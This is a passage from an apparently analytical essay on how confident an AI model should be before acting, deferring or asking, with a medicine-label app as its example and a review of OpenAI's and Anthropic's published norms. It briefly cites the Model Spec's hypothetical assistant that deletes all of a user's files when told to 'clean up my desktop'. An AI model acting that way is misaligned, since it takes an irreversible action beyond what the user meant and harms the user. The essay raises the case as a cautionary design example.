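| A person's confidence threshold | people's accuracy where they switch, and a calibrated model | fit to costs that differ between person and model |
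| A cost-based threshold | R and a calibrated model | behaviour that users can easily predict |
| A threshold set by the user | a setting that reliably changes behaviour | protection from users' misjudgements |
| Extra caution about irreversible or repeated errors | a way to recognise such cases | speed and helpers' time |
| A published, consistent threshold | regular testing | the best decision in some individual cases |

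Giving models a person's confidence threshold corrects for differences in ability. With a threshold of 0.75, the weaker model switches at level 2.4, the person at 3.4 and the stronger model at 4.4. But the person may have learned that threshold in a pharmacy where a colleague checks every prescription. An app whose user can't check the label should have a higher threshold.

A cost-based threshold gives the lowest average cost if its inputs are right, but it can look erratic. With R = 2 for a vitamin and R = 10 for a heart medicine, the weaker model would stop naming the vitamin's dose at level 3.5 and the heart medicine's at level 1.6. A user who didn't know the reason might think the app reads some boxes badly.

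Users often know things that affect how bad a wrong answer or a deferral would be, such as whether the pharmacy is open or a neighbour can check the box. That is a good reason to let them set the threshold. But when a carer sets it for a patient, the patient takes the tablets and bears the risk, and many users don't know whether they want 80% or 95%. A developer could set a minimum threshold and let users raise it as far as they like. Since models often fail to apply a threshold stated in a prompt, separate software would probably have to enforce it.

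Irreversible acts clearly warrant extra caution. A model can ask before it deletes a file or sends a payment, and still write drafts and run searches without asking. Asking slows the work somewhat, and no list of irreversible acts will be complete.

A fault in a model can make every copy misread the same design of label, whereas a careless pharmacist misreads one label. Repetition alone doesn't change the threshold. A thousand wrong answers do a thousand times as much harm as one, but a thousand calls to a pharmacist are also a thousand times the burden of one, so R stays the same. R rises only if the harm grows faster than the number of errors.

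Suppose 100 copies each have a 1% chance of misreading a label, so that on average one does. If their errors are independent, the chance that more than ten copies are wrong is below one in a million. If they all share the same fault, there is a 1% chance that all 100 are wrong. Each error does 4 units of harm, and 100 errors at once overwhelm the local hospital, which adds 600 units. The average harm per error is then (400 + 600)/100 = 10, so R rises from 4 to 10 and the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90.

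Copies of a model can also all defer at once. If a new label design leads every copy to refer its users to the pharmacist on the same afternoon, the queue grows and each user waits longer. Shared faults therefore justify more caution only if many simultaneous errors are harder to cope with than many simultaneous requests for help.

A published threshold can be simple. For example, a company might promise that its app names a dose only for kinds of label it reads correctly at least 95% of the time. Outsiders could test the promise, and users could plan around it, even if the app didn't switch where a person would. The 95% corresponds to an R of 20, which is too strict for vitamins and perhaps too lax for a drug with a narrow safe range. Consistency isn't enough by itself, since a model that always guesses is perfectly consistent.

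These targets can be combined. A company could set a threshold for each of a few classes of action based on the consequences of errors, publish the thresholds, and let users ask for more caution. The thresholds would fit individual cases less precisely, but users would have only a few rules to learn.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers also publish rules about when a model should ask and when it should proceed. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant was supposed to consider which actions depended on assumptions about the user's goals and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

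OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgement in "situations their instructions don't explicitly address". According to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), when a request is ambiguous, GPT, as the Spec now calls the model, should cover the possible readings if it can, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. It should also check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

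OpenAI sets a stricter rule for side effects. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new Model Spec with the August version, GPT needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user well beyond what the request implies or harm other people beyond what social norms accept. In the August version, no instruction could override the rule on side effects, but users can now override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he also reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference. The rule now resembles a cautious default with a threshold that the user sets.

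日本時事新聞 also describes an example from the Spec in which a user's instructions conflict. The user once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse, and now asks it to order a chocolate lava cake. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding. Placing the order without asking would break the rules because it ignores the earlier request, and flatly refusing would break them too.

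A confidence threshold alone would not always lead GPT to ask that question. GPT might be 95% sure that the user will want the cake, which would be enough to act on for most values of R. But some choices belong to the user even when a model can predict them well, and according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT should help users think a choice over rather than act as if its forecast had settled it.

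Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the values and behaviour that the company intends its Claude models to have. Anthropic uses the document in training. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be "genuinely helpful" and also "broadly safe", which includes "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI". When an instruction is vague, helpfulness is often a reason to proceed, and oversight can be a reason to ask first. Neither aim specifies how sure Claude should be before it acts. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Outsiders can probably test compliance with a rule about permission more easily than good character.

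Published norms also describe how a company wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they actually behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Where people do set the standard

One of the Spec's five values is care, which according to Newsroom America includes following relevant social and professional norms. A human standard makes sense for courtesy, because only the person being asked can judge how annoying an unnecessary question is. If people would rather have a robot hold up a block and say "this one?" than ask beforehand which block they mean, that is a good reason to build the robot to do so.

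Models should switch where people want a machine to switch, which may not be where people switch with each other. Someone might accept ten questions from a new colleague who will remember the answers, but not from an app that asks the same questions again the next day. Developers therefore have to study how people respond to a model's questions as well as how often people ask questions themselves.

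People also set the standard when the right answer is a human judgement, such as whether a joke is funny or a remark is rude. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, 117 people judged items from nine AI tests, most of them about social situations, morality or humour. They agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time on average, but only 45% of the time on whether a remark was supportive, which is less than the 50% expected from guessing.

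The official answer for the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was "unsupportive". Participants rated the remark 69 on average, on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive, though their ratings varied widely. A model that called the remark mildly supportive and added that opinions differ would describe the participants' judgement better than the official answer does.

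When people disagree about such questions, the right answer includes their disagreement, but a model doesn't have to abstain because of it. If 60% of people would find a joke offensive, a model with that information can give the figure with full confidence. It has reason to defer if it lacks information about how opinion is divided, or if the user wants to know how one particular friend would react.

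The same paper warns that reproducing human patterns of error may be counterproductive for tasks with an objective standard, such as proving theorems. An app that reads medicine labels faces both kinds of question. The dose on the box is a matter of fact, but users are the best judges of how the app should word a refusal and how many new photographs it can reasonably request.
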